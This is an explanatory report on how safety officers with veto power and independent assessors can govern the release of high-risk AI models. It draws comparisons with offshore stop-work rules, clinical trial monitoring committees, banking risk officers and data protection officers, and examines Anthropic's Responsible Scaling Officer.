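# Safety Officers with Veto Power and Independent Safety Assessment in High-Risk AI

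## What safety vetoes and independent assessments are

A safety veto, or stop power, is the authority to prevent or delay a product's release, or to halt a product already in use. The people running the product cannot override that decision on their own. An independent assessment is a judgement of safety by people who have no stake in the release and are outside the product's chain of command. Spaceflight, aviation and banking have long had versions of both. AI developers adopted them later and mostly by choice. In September 2023, AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

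A company can have either arrangement without the other. An officer with a veto may have to rely entirely on test results from the team that wants to launch, and an outside laboratory that finds a serious fault in a model may have no power to block its release.

### Which AI counts as high-risk

High-risk AI is AI whose failure or misuse could cause serious harm. With general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the danger comes from what they can do. The companies in METR's comparison worry most often about models that could help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or do AI research at the level of a human expert. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is reached when a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warned that such abilities can emerge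 unpredictably as models grow, and that some are discovered only long after release. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define as those no more than a year behind the state of the art.

In medicine, transport and public administration the danger comes from the job the system does. A program that reads X-rays, brakes a car or decides who receives a benefit can ruin lives without any capability that would alarm a weapons expert. (The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" more narrowly, for a legal category of systems whose providers carry specific duties.)

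The same product can be high-risk on both counts, because a hospital's software may run on a general-purpose model that another company trained. Either organization can then stop its use, the model's developer by withholding the model and the hospital by refusing to switch the software on. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the hospital's supplier would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. They add that someone would still need to assess the system in the setting where it will be used.

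### From training to release

Before releasing a model, the developer trains it on vast amounts of data. Staff then run evaluations to find out what the model can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and compare the results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Anthropic, for example, found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomy. A model reaches the higher autonomy threshold when it can replace large groups of leading researchers or greatly speed up their work. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

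Someone then has to approve the result, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, describes one way to do this. Subject experts assess the dangers and draft a risk report, which covers the harm the company's models could do and why the company thinks going ahead is worth the risk. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the framework. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management with oversight roles.

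The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other developers' models pose anyway. Anthropic writes a risk report every three to six months rather than for each model, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

A company can restrict a model's release without cancelling it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and put off wider release until it had stronger safeguards against misuse. In June it released a newer model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, with blocks on high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, without the relevant blocks, for a small number of trusted partners. So a safety officer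 who objects to a launch may only be asking for a smaller audience or a better filter. But Schuett points out that once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take them back.

Financial pressure affects all of these steps. The people who test a model are often the ones who built it, and Schuett argues that they have strong incentives to launch quickly and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or give "premature sign-off" to keep a launch on schedule. Schuett also argues that the people who must approve the decision have every reason to find the safeguards adequate, because a pause would be so expensive. Short release cycles also leave little time for a pause. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and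 colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a three-month hold would take up most of that time.

Investors add to the pressure to release models. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic needs its models on the market to pay bills of that size.

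Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed while it has clear evidence of a lead, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The argument about rivals has some force, but any developer in a race can make it, which is presumably why Anthropic wants the board and the trust to approve a risk report that depends on it. METR's comparison lists nine of the twelve companies as having written conditions for halting a deployment, and it includes Anthropic because of the older text.

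Rushing a product out can also lose a company money. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Such losses give a company a financial reason to listen to its safety staff, at least about faults that customers will notice.

### Advising, approving, delaying and vetoing

A safety officer, whatever the job title, is the named person responsible for judging whether a system is safe enough to proceed. Suppose she learns two days before a launch that a filter meant to block questions about weapons fails too often. Her options depend on her powers.

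If a safety officer is only an adviser, she writes a memo, which the head of the product reads and may launch anyway. This doesn't overrule her, because she has no authority to decide on the launch.

If the safety officer is an approver, the launch needs her signature, and she can hold it simply by not signing. This gives her a strong position as long as nobody can sign in her place. The position is also uncomfortable, because the company expects her to sign and she shares responsibility for whatever she signs.

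A safety officer with the power to delay can hold the launch for a fixed time or until the filter passes a test, after which it goes ahead whether or not she agrees. An officer with a full veto can refuse for as long as she remains unconvinced. If the launch doesn't require her signature, however, she has to act to stop it, and she loses the chance if she hears about the filter too late.

A power to delay or refuse counts as a stop power here if the head of the product cannot set the decision aside alone. Someone more senior may still be able to override it, which means deciding to proceed despite the objection. A veto that can be overridden may still be worth having, because it forces a named person to make the decision and answer for it. But if the chief executive runs the product day to day, an officer whom the chief executive can overrule is only an adviser.

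Titles are generally a poor guide to how much authority a safety officer or committee has over releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases together with the chief executive, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to management, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release.

### Reviewers, auditors and outside assessors

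The safety officer also needs to know whether she can trust what she is told about the filter. Internal review is a check by staff of the organisation that made the system, including staff outside the product team. For example, Anthropic staff look for weaknesses in the company's draft risk reports. They know the system well, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

Internal audit, in the technical sense used here, is a unit that reports to the board instead of to management and checks whether the company's risk controls work. Schuett notes that people outside corporate governance also use the phrase for any audit a company carries out on itself. In Schuett's explanation, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report. At an AI developer, the auditors could also examine the stop power.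 Gomez and colleagues include release gates, escalation routes and controls on overrides among the things an internal audit should cover.

Independent assessment, as defined at the start, requires more distance from a company than an employee can easily have. Brundage and colleagues define four terms for what assessors do. *Verification* confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Evaluation* measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. An *assessment* involves one or both, and an *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party of whether a company's statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. Most outsiders work from public information and public products, which Brundage and colleagues consider too little to support real assurance. One remedy is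 the embedded assessor, an outsider with continuing access to a company's internal systems and staff. Engineering standards also distinguish degrees of independence.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies commonly sort these jobs with the "three lines" model of risk management. It probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a widely used version in 2013, and the IIA (2020) revised it and dropped "of defense" from the name. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out which roles at an AI company would belong to each line. The table follows his scheme and adds the safety officer and the release decision.

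| Position | Who holds it | Part in a release |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Research leads, product managers and the executives above them | Build the system, manage its risks, propose the launch |
| Second line | Risk and compliance staff, and usually the safety officer | Support and challenge the first line |
| Third line | Internal audit | Checks the work of both other lines and reports to the board |
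| Governing body | The board of directors | Oversees management and can replace the chief executive |
| Outside the company | External auditors, testing laboratories, regulators | Give a judgement from beyond management's reach |

A safety officer with a veto does not fit neatly in the second line, as an adviser would. Schuett places a company's lawyers in the second line only if they support decision-makers and have no power to decide themselves. By that test, an officer who can block a launch belongs partly to the first line. The IIA is more relaxed about mixing the roles, and accepts that a chief risk officer may report directly to the board. But it holds that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management" whatever their reporting lines, because their work is part of how management decides.

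Under the IIA's principles, auditors could not hold the veto and remain independent. Internal audit protects its independence by taking no management decisions and by declining to give assurance on activities it was recently responsible for. An auditor with a veto would later have to audit their own decisions to block or allow launches. A company that wants both a veto and an independent opinion on how well the veto works therefore needs at least two people, in different parts of the organisation.

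Critics of the model doubt that the lines work under pressure. Schuett reports their main complaints: companies have tended to reward the first line for profit over caution, and the second line is too close to the profit-makers, often lacks the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Internal audit has a similar weakness, since senior managers often find informal ways to influence it. There is also a danger that when several people share responsibility for a risk, none of them will take it.

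It is unclear whether the model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation followed it, but the survey left out those unfamiliar with the model, and popularity is weak evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of the model's effect on risk. The closest research he found covered internal audit alone, and included a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but this does not show that actual risk fell more. Schuett also doubted that results from other industries would apply to AI companies, given their emphasis on research and unusually broad risks.

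A more direct test of stop powers and independent assessments is whether they change what a company releases, and when, even if that costs money. Evidence that they do would be a launch that was delayed, limited to a smaller audience or cancelled, at a real loss, because someone with the authority to object did so. An unused veto is harder to interpret. Product teams may be fixing faults early because they know the safety officer can stop them, or the officer may have learned not to use the veto.

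## The parts of a power to stop a release

An outsider judging a safety officer's power to block a launch needs to know what happens if she does nothing, which activities she can stop, what entitles her to stop them, who can override her, and how the stop ends.

### The default

A power to stop a release can take the form of an approval rule, where the release needs a signature, or an objection rule, where it goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has an approval rule. A model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety argument adequate. NVIDIA's framework is closer to an objection rule, since it describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in launch decisions.

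The default matters most when a committee is divided or late, because it determines whether inaction releases a model or holds it back. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) notes that high voting thresholds can bias a board towards inaction. Suppose a committee of seven needs five votes to act, and four members think a model is dangerous. Under an objection rule the four are one vote short of stopping the release, but under an approval rule the model is held back because the other three cannot approve it.

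A default can also apply when evidence is missing. Magic, a developer of coding models, has a policy of halting development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous abilities are ready. Without such a rule, a team that hasn't run a test can truthfully report that it found no danger.

### Scope

A stop power may cover training, use inside the company, public release or systems already in use. In METR's comparison, eight of the twelve companies had written conditions for halting development, and nine had them for halting deployment. A power limited to public release does not cover unreleased models, even though a thief can steal them and staff may be using them for research well before the public sees them.

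When a model reaches Google DeepMind's thresholds for automating AI research, the company requires approval before large-scale internal use as well as before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a say over development as well as deployment, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's framework. This review matters because stopping a model becomes more expensive once the company has promised it to a customer. Outsiders may not hear about internal use until later. If Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

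Stopping a system already in use is harder, because people depend on it. A hospital that has built a model into its daily work may suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from a month's wait for a new version. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework dealt with this by replacing a withdrawn model with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. In its framework, xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down completely if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

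### Fixed thresholds and free judgement

Some triggers are numerical thresholds. Before deployment, xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. A fixed threshold is hard to argue down just before a launch, and outsiders can check whether a model meets it. But it protects people only if the company sets it at a sensible level. xAI also requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, so a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would pass.

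Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. In 2024 it dropped tests specified in advance, arguing that they may miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warrants. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. The remaining thresholds need interpretation too. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". An officer can hardly rely on a threshold that the company may redefine as its models approach it, even though there may be good reasons to do so.

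Medical researchers face the same choice when they decide in advance what would end a trial early. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the plan for a bowel cancer trial, sets numerical limits. The trial ends after its first 80 patients if fewer than half of those on the new treatment get the complete operation, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the comparison group. *Antidepressants for the prevention of depression following first-episode psychosis (ADEPP)* leaves more to judgement, with the trial stopping early if the difference between treatments would be "convincing to the clinical community".

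An AI company could use both kinds of trigger. Failing a fixed test would stop the release automatically, and the officer could also stop it for a reason nobody had foreseen.

### Overrides

According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding on the company. An outside board can have a contract with the company, but the worst legal consequence of breaking it is contractual liability, and a rich company might simply pay. In 2023 the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts stay up.

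Someone can nearly always override a stop, so the strength of the power depends largely on how hard the company makes it to do so. For example, a contract could let the directors override an ethics board only by the same majority that the board reached, so they could override a unanimous objection only by a unanimous vote.

Records and disclosure also make overrides harder. An executive who must sign a statement of reasons knows that it will be on file if the release goes wrong. If the directors receive the statement before the launch, they have time to step in, whereas a notice afterwards can only help them assign blame. Telling a regulator or the public adds outside pressure. The company could disclose the override but withhold the technical details, which might help an attacker.

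### How a stop ends

A stop can end on a set date, when the system passes a test, or when a named person lifts it. Microsoft's framework commits the company to pause until its safeguards catch up with the risk. Amazon's keeps a model off the market until the company has added adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead, but it may go ahead once it no longer believes that its lead is significant, even if the danger remains.

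Someone also has to decide whether the condition for restarting has been met. If the product team can certify its own repair, it can undo the stop without anyone formally overriding the officer. Leaving the decision to the officer avoids this, though she may be slow to admit that her first judgement was too cautious. A deadline for retesting would at least prevent a stop from continuing only because nobody had looked at the new evidence.

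### The chance of stopping an unsafe release

Suppose that a company is about to release a model that really is unsafe. For the stop power to work, someone must refer the case to the officer, which happens with probability *r*. Given a referral, she must detect the danger, with probability *d*. Having detected it, she must use her power, with probability *e*. Finally, nobody must override her. If *o* is the probability of an override once she has acted, the whole chain is:

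**chance of stopping an unsafe release = r × d × e × (1 − o)**

The numbers in the table are invented, and serve only to show how the chain behaves.

| Case | r | d | e | o | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 30% |
| Nobody can override | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 38% |
| Officer more willing to act | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 45% |
| Both changes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 57% |

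Seven in ten unsafe releases get through with the starting figures, even though none of those figures looks terrible on its own. Abolishing overrides raises the share of unsafe releases stopped by about eight percentage points. Raising the officer's willingness to act from 0.6 to 0.9 raises it by about fifteen, so rules on her dismissal and pay can matter more than the wording of her veto. Even an officer who always acted and whom nobody could override would stop only 63% of unsafe releases, because she would never hear of some and would misjudge others. Better testing would be the main way to raise that limit.

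In practice the factors affect one another. An officer whose last two objections were overridden may not bother with a third, so a high *o* can lower *e*. Abolishing overrides could also lower *e* if the officer became afraid to make a final decision. A drop from 0.6 to 0.48 would erase the whole gain from abolishing them.

### How much risk justifies a stop

The chain leaves open what counts as unsafe. Let *p* be the probability that a release causes a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of delay. If a delay would remove the danger, stopping pays when:

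**p × L > C, or equally p > C ÷ L**

In a hypothetical case where the delay costs $50 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, stopping the release is worth the cost once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.5%. But a company rarely pays for all the harm it does to strangers, and it can go bankrupt before it has compensated them. If the company would bear a tenth of the loss, its own *L* is $1 billion and its threshold rises to 5%.

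Suppose the officer puts the probability at 2%. The expected loss to everyone is $200 million, four times the cost of the delay. The company's expected share is $20 million, so its managers do better financially by launching. An officer told to protect the company should therefore approve a release that an officer told to protect the public should stop, even if they have identical vetoes and agree on all the facts.

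A company can write the wider standard into the officer's instructions. The goal in Anthropic's framework is for the benefits of its models to outweigh their downsides "from the perspective of the world at large", and OpenAI requires its directors to consider only its mission on safety matters. The wider standard doesn't always favour stopping, because users lose out when a useful model arrives late. If those losses raised the cost of delay to $200 million, the threshold would be 2%. If the delay removed only half of the danger, the threshold would double again, to 4%.

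The amount of proof required matters as much as whose losses count. In *Maximising engagement, motivation and long term change*, the plan for a trial of diabetes education for children, the monitors report if there is "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that part of the programme is clearly right or wrong for patients. That standard may suit an education programme, but a safety officer who waited for such proof in the example above would approve a model with an even chance of causing a $10 billion disaster.

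### Stop-work authority

Some hazardous workplaces give everyone the power to stop work. The US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, added this "stop-work authority" to its rules for oil and gas operators in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives all personnel the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order must obey it immediately, and the operator's procedures must protect the person who gave it from reprisals.

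Work resumes when the one person on each facility designated to hold "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger is absent or has passed. Someone must record that decision in writing as soon as practicable. Operators must also train new staff in the procedure and review it at every safety meeting.

US research laboratories have similar rules. At SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, a stop takes precedence over "all other priorities and procedures". Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* cites a federal regulation that lets workers decline a task if they reasonably believe it may pose an imminent risk of physical harm.

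Stop-work authority largely removes the need for a referral, since the person who sees the danger can act on it. An override can come only after the work has stopped. The weak point is that workers may be unwilling to use the authority. The labourers interviewed for *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives* feared losing their jobs or future work if they complained, even about a ladder. One worked for three days with an injured hand because his supervisor threatened to replace him. The interviews concerned complaints in general, but workers with a formal right to stop work would have to overcome the same fear to use it.

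An AI company could use this arrangement for a system already in use. An engineer who saw a safety filter failing could switch the model off and explain afterwards. The arrangement is less suited to release decisions. The signs that a model could help someone build a weapon are scattered across test results that few employees see, and the harm might come months later, so it would be hard to call the danger imminent.

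### Data monitoring committees

In clinical trials, a few specialists make the judgement, and they formally have less power. A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who examine a trial's results while it is running. They recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor, often a drug company, makes the final decision.

Investigators and funders typically monitored the early randomised trials themselves, without agreed numerical criteria, according to Ellenberg's *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012). In 1967, an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal monitoring committees. The group reasoned that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from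 the US drug regulator, the FDA. FDA rules still require a committee only for certain emergency trials without patients' consent, but the agency strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness.

A committee that can only make recommendations still has influence, partly because it is often the only group that sees the results "unblinded", meaning broken down by treatment. The sponsor stays blind because knowing which treatment was ahead could bias the way it ran the rest of the trial. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the trial's leaders learn only whether the committee recommends continuing. A sponsor therefore has little evidence to use against a recommendation to stop.

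FDA also wants every member to agree to a written charter setting out the rules before the first look at the results, and ideally before the trial enrols anyone. Members should have no other part in running the trial and no significant financial ties to the sponsor beyond their fee. These conditions make it difficult for the sponsor to change the rules after an unwelcome result, or to suggest that the committee had something to gain.

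People other than the sponsor also read the recommendation. FDA advises committees to put their reasons in a form that the sponsor can pass to ethics boards and the agency, and asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation. It may also request the committee's records after the trial. In the bowel cancer trial, the leaders must notify the ethics committee whenever they depart from the monitors' advice. Under the eCFR, a sponsor that rejects the advice must still review the safety evidence as it comes in and report relevant information to FDA. It will also need the agency's approval to sell the drug.

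Professional opinion goes further than the law. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* tells sponsors never to override the committee, and warns that interference can bias the results and endanger participants. Such guidance is not evidence of how often sponsors comply.

An AI company could copy the charter, the use of outside members and the practice of giving written reasons, and could send every recommendation to its directors or a regulator. It would find it harder to restrict who sees the test results, because engineers need them to repair the model, and managers who have seen them can dispute them. An AI safety board whose decisions are not legally binding would have to rely more on the pressures listed in *How to design an AI ethics board*: the board can publish its decision, its members can resign, employees can threaten to leave and shareholders can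 protest. Most of these work only if the board knows about the danger, and an outside board depends heavily on what the company chooses to show it.

### Needless delay and complacency

The usual objection to a veto is that it will hold up safe products while everyone else stops worrying about safety. Clinical trials offer some support for the first concern. In 2011 the chairman of FDA's cancer drug advisory committee criticised Pfizer and its monitoring committee for ending a trial of the drug Sutent early. The chairman thought the decision might have helped the patients on placebo but was a disservice to other people with the disease, according to Pink Sheet's *ODAC Chairman Rebukes Pfizer, Data Monitoring Committee Over Sutent Trial Conduct* (2011). Victor Montori, a critic of early stopping quoted in I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009), said that until recently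 committee members had limited information about its downsides, but acknowledged that the committees may prevent some early stops.

Pfizer's trial ended because the drug seemed to be working, so it is only loosely comparable to a blocked release. In both cases, though, a committee can protect the people it has in mind at the expense of others. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* includes future patients among the people whose interests a committee has to balance. At an AI company, the corresponding group would be the people who could have used the model.

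Repeated testing will also eventually lead to needless stops. The FDA warns that a committee that repeatedly checks for harm may eventually find apparent harm by chance. If a safe model went through twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A sensible officer would repeat a failed test before stopping a release.

Whether the veto is worth its needless stops depends on how much harm an unsafe release would cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 releases, five are unsafe, and with the starting numbers in the table, the veto stops about 1.5 of them. If the officer also sees danger in a tenth of the safe releases that reach her, and false alarms go through the rest of the chain just as real ones do, she also stops about four safe releases, so most of her stops are mistakes. At $50 million each, the stops cost about $280 million.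 They prevent losses of about $15 billion if each unsafe release would have caused a $10 billion disaster, but only about $150 million if each would have caused a $100 million loss. In the second case, the company would do better without the veto. The objection is therefore right about many ordinary products but much weaker where a failure could be catastrophic.

A company can also make its mistakes less damaging. FDA's guidance gives monitoring committees several options short of ending a trial, such as lowering the dose, excluding the patients most at risk or suspending enrolment until they have resolved a doubt. A safety officer could likewise limit a release's audience or switch off one feature. FDA also accepts less proof for stopping a trial over harm than over benefit, knowing that this will mean some needless stops but fewer injuries.

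Complacency could do more damage because it increases the number of unsafe releases the officer has to catch. Suppose again that five releases in 100 are unsafe and the veto stops 30% of them, so 3.5 get through. If the product teams became less careful and proposed more than about seven unsafe releases in 100, more than five would reach the public, which is worse than if the company had no veto.

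But a veto can also give teams a motive to find faults early, because a team whose launch is blocked misses its date and has to do the repair. The motive disappears if the officer's staff do the testing and fixing for the team. Companies can also state that the veto doesn't relieve anyone else of responsibility. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to divide responsibility for severe risks among the board, the executives and the operational teams, as well as any auditors. Offshore operators give workers a duty to stop work and have a designated person decide when it restarts.

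## What protects the person who holds the power

An officer deciding whether to block a launch will think about what happens to her afterward. Suppose the chief executive has already promised the product to a large customer. He can dismiss her, or he can keep her in the job but stop inviting her to the meetings where engineers discuss test results, or cut her team from ten people to three so that no review finishes on time. If the company pays her in shares, delaying the launch may also shrink her savings. Her formal powers stay the same, but if she expects these consequences, she may persuade herself that the product's safety filter is probably good enough.

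It is also hard to prove why someone lost a job, because a company can nearly always find another reason for letting them go. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, left in 2004 and later told a parliamentary committee that the chief executive had dismissed him for warning that the bank was growing too fast. The chief executive denied this, and an inquiry that HBOS commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG rejected Moore's claims. The bank needed a rescue in 2008, but that does not establish why Moore lost his job.

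### Three protected offices

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. Under Article 38, the organisation must involve her "properly and in a timely manner" in all matters concerning personal data, and give her the resources she needs and access to the data and the systems that process it. It must ensure that nobody instructs her on how to do her job, and it may not dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. She advises, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator, but she has no veto, so management can go ahead against her advice.

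The Qualified Person in a medicines factory has far more power. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code for human medicines, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. She normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years' practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, she must certify in a register that it complies with the law and the product's authorisation. Inspectors can consult the register for at least five years. The manufacturer must enable her to do her work, for example by providing facilities. It must tell the regulator before it changes its Qualified Person, or immediately if the change is unexpected.

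*Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) sets out how a bank should protect its chief risk officer. It was published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators. The board or its risk committee should approve her appointment, dismissal, pay and budget, and review her performance. If the bank removes her, it should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator. She should have access to any information she needs and be able to meet the board without executive directors present. She should have no responsibility for a business that earns revenue, and in principle should not hold another senior post. These principles are only guidance and give her no general veto, but EU banking law bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role.

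### Appointment and removal

If the chief executive alone can dismiss the safety officer, he can get around her veto by firing her. Requiring the board to approve her removal makes him justify it to people who aren't running the launch. Public disclosure of the removal deters him further, because investors and journalists will ask what she had objected to. These protections fail if the directors are his allies, or if he makes the job so unpleasant that she resigns.

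Article 38 has a narrower gap, because it forbids dismissing a data protection officer only for performing the officer's tasks. A company may still dismiss its officer for some other reason, real or invented. German law closes much of this gap by requiring a serious cause. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice allowed Germany to keep this stricter rule after a company dismissed its officer during a reorganisation. The court added that national law must not protect an officer who is no longer fit for the job. An AI company would need the same exception, because an officer nobody could remove might be incompetent or block everything.

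Much of the Qualified Person's protection comes from the rule that no batch can be released without certification. A manufacturer that dismissed its only Qualified Person for rejecting a batch would still have no certificate, and could certify nothing else until it found a replacement. But a large manufacturer with several Qualified Persons could ask a more accommodating one. An AI company could adopt a similar rule by blocking every release while the safety officer's post is vacant. To make it harder to get approval by switching officers, it could give any replacement the written objection to read first.

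Anthropic discloses much less about its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining the position. Anthropic has made this promise since the policy's first version, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so managers cannot formally abolish the job on their own. But the policy does not disclose who appoints the RSO or can remove them, how long they serve, or whether the company would announce their removal.

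In practice the RSO may be very hard to dismiss, for reasons unrelated to the policy. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, identified him as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. According to the website AI Productivity, Kaplan took over from another founder, Sam McCandlish. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes a founders' company that holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each of the seven founders has one vote in that company.

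So if Kaplan still holds the job, he helps control the company that employs him. That protects him personally, but a hired successor would not have the same protection. It also depends on the other founders. The trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, which might help an RSO who had fallen out with the founders. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

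### The reporting line

A safety officer who reports to the head of the product has to send her objections through the person she is objecting to. Reporting to the chief executive is better, but the chief executive also wants the product to launch. The Basel principles therefore give the chief risk officer direct access to the board. With the same access, a safety officer can meet the directors without the chief executive and tell them that a test was inadequate.

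Direct access to the board helps the safety officer only if the directors understand her objections and have time to act. A board that meets once a quarter may learn of an objection after the model is on the market, so she also needs the right to call a meeting. She may have to use that right sparingly, since she still works with the executives every day.

When Anthropic's chief executive and RSO tell the board and the trust that they have approved a risk report, they must include the internal criticism of it. This lets the directors see what the two approvers discounted, but normally only after the decision. Anthropic also doesn't disclose whom the RSO reports to or whether he can meet the board without the chief executive.

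### Pay

Bonuses are the simpler problem. If the officer's bonus depends on shipping products, the company is paying her to approve them. Under the Basel principles, banks should set the pay of risk staff independently of the businesses they oversee, and judge those staff mainly on the objectives of their own role. A badly chosen objective can still do harm. For example, an officer whose target is to finish reviews within two weeks has a reason to stop asking questions as the deadline approaches.

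Shares are more difficult, because they tie her wealth to the company even if nobody touches her salary. Kaplan held about 242 million shares, including options and stock units close to vesting (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price, his stake would be worth about $20 billion, before the cost of exercising his options and any sales in the offering. If a delayed launch lowered the share price by 1%, he would lose about $200 million on paper.

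This may overstate the pressure on him. Gerut reported that each founder has pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy, although the pledges aren't legally binding. If Kaplan keeps his pledge, he would personally lose about $40 million, and with billions left he may not care much. But he might worry about what the charities would lose. Owning shares can also encourage caution, since a disaster could ruin the company, but the share price doesn't reflect all the harm to strangers.

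The pay tables in Anthropic's filing cover only two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, because the company doesn't count the others as executive officers. Gerut infers that Kaplan received the same awards, because all seven founders hold identical numbers of options and stock units, which closely match the grants disclosed for the Amodeis. The Amodeis each earn a salary of $1.4 million a year, and their recent stock awards pay out in instalments over several years if they stay. These figures describe a founder's pay, and Anthropic's policy does not disclose who sets the RSO's pay or whether any of it depends on how he does that job.

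An ordinary employee in the post might own far less stock than a founder, but it could be most of her wealth, and she would usually lose any unvested shares if dismissed. A company could pay her in cash, or let her keep her unvested shares if it removed her without the board finding misconduct. It could also have her sell existing shares on a fixed schedule, so that she couldn't time her approvals to the market. These measures would do little to ease the pressure on a founder whose fortune is already in the company.

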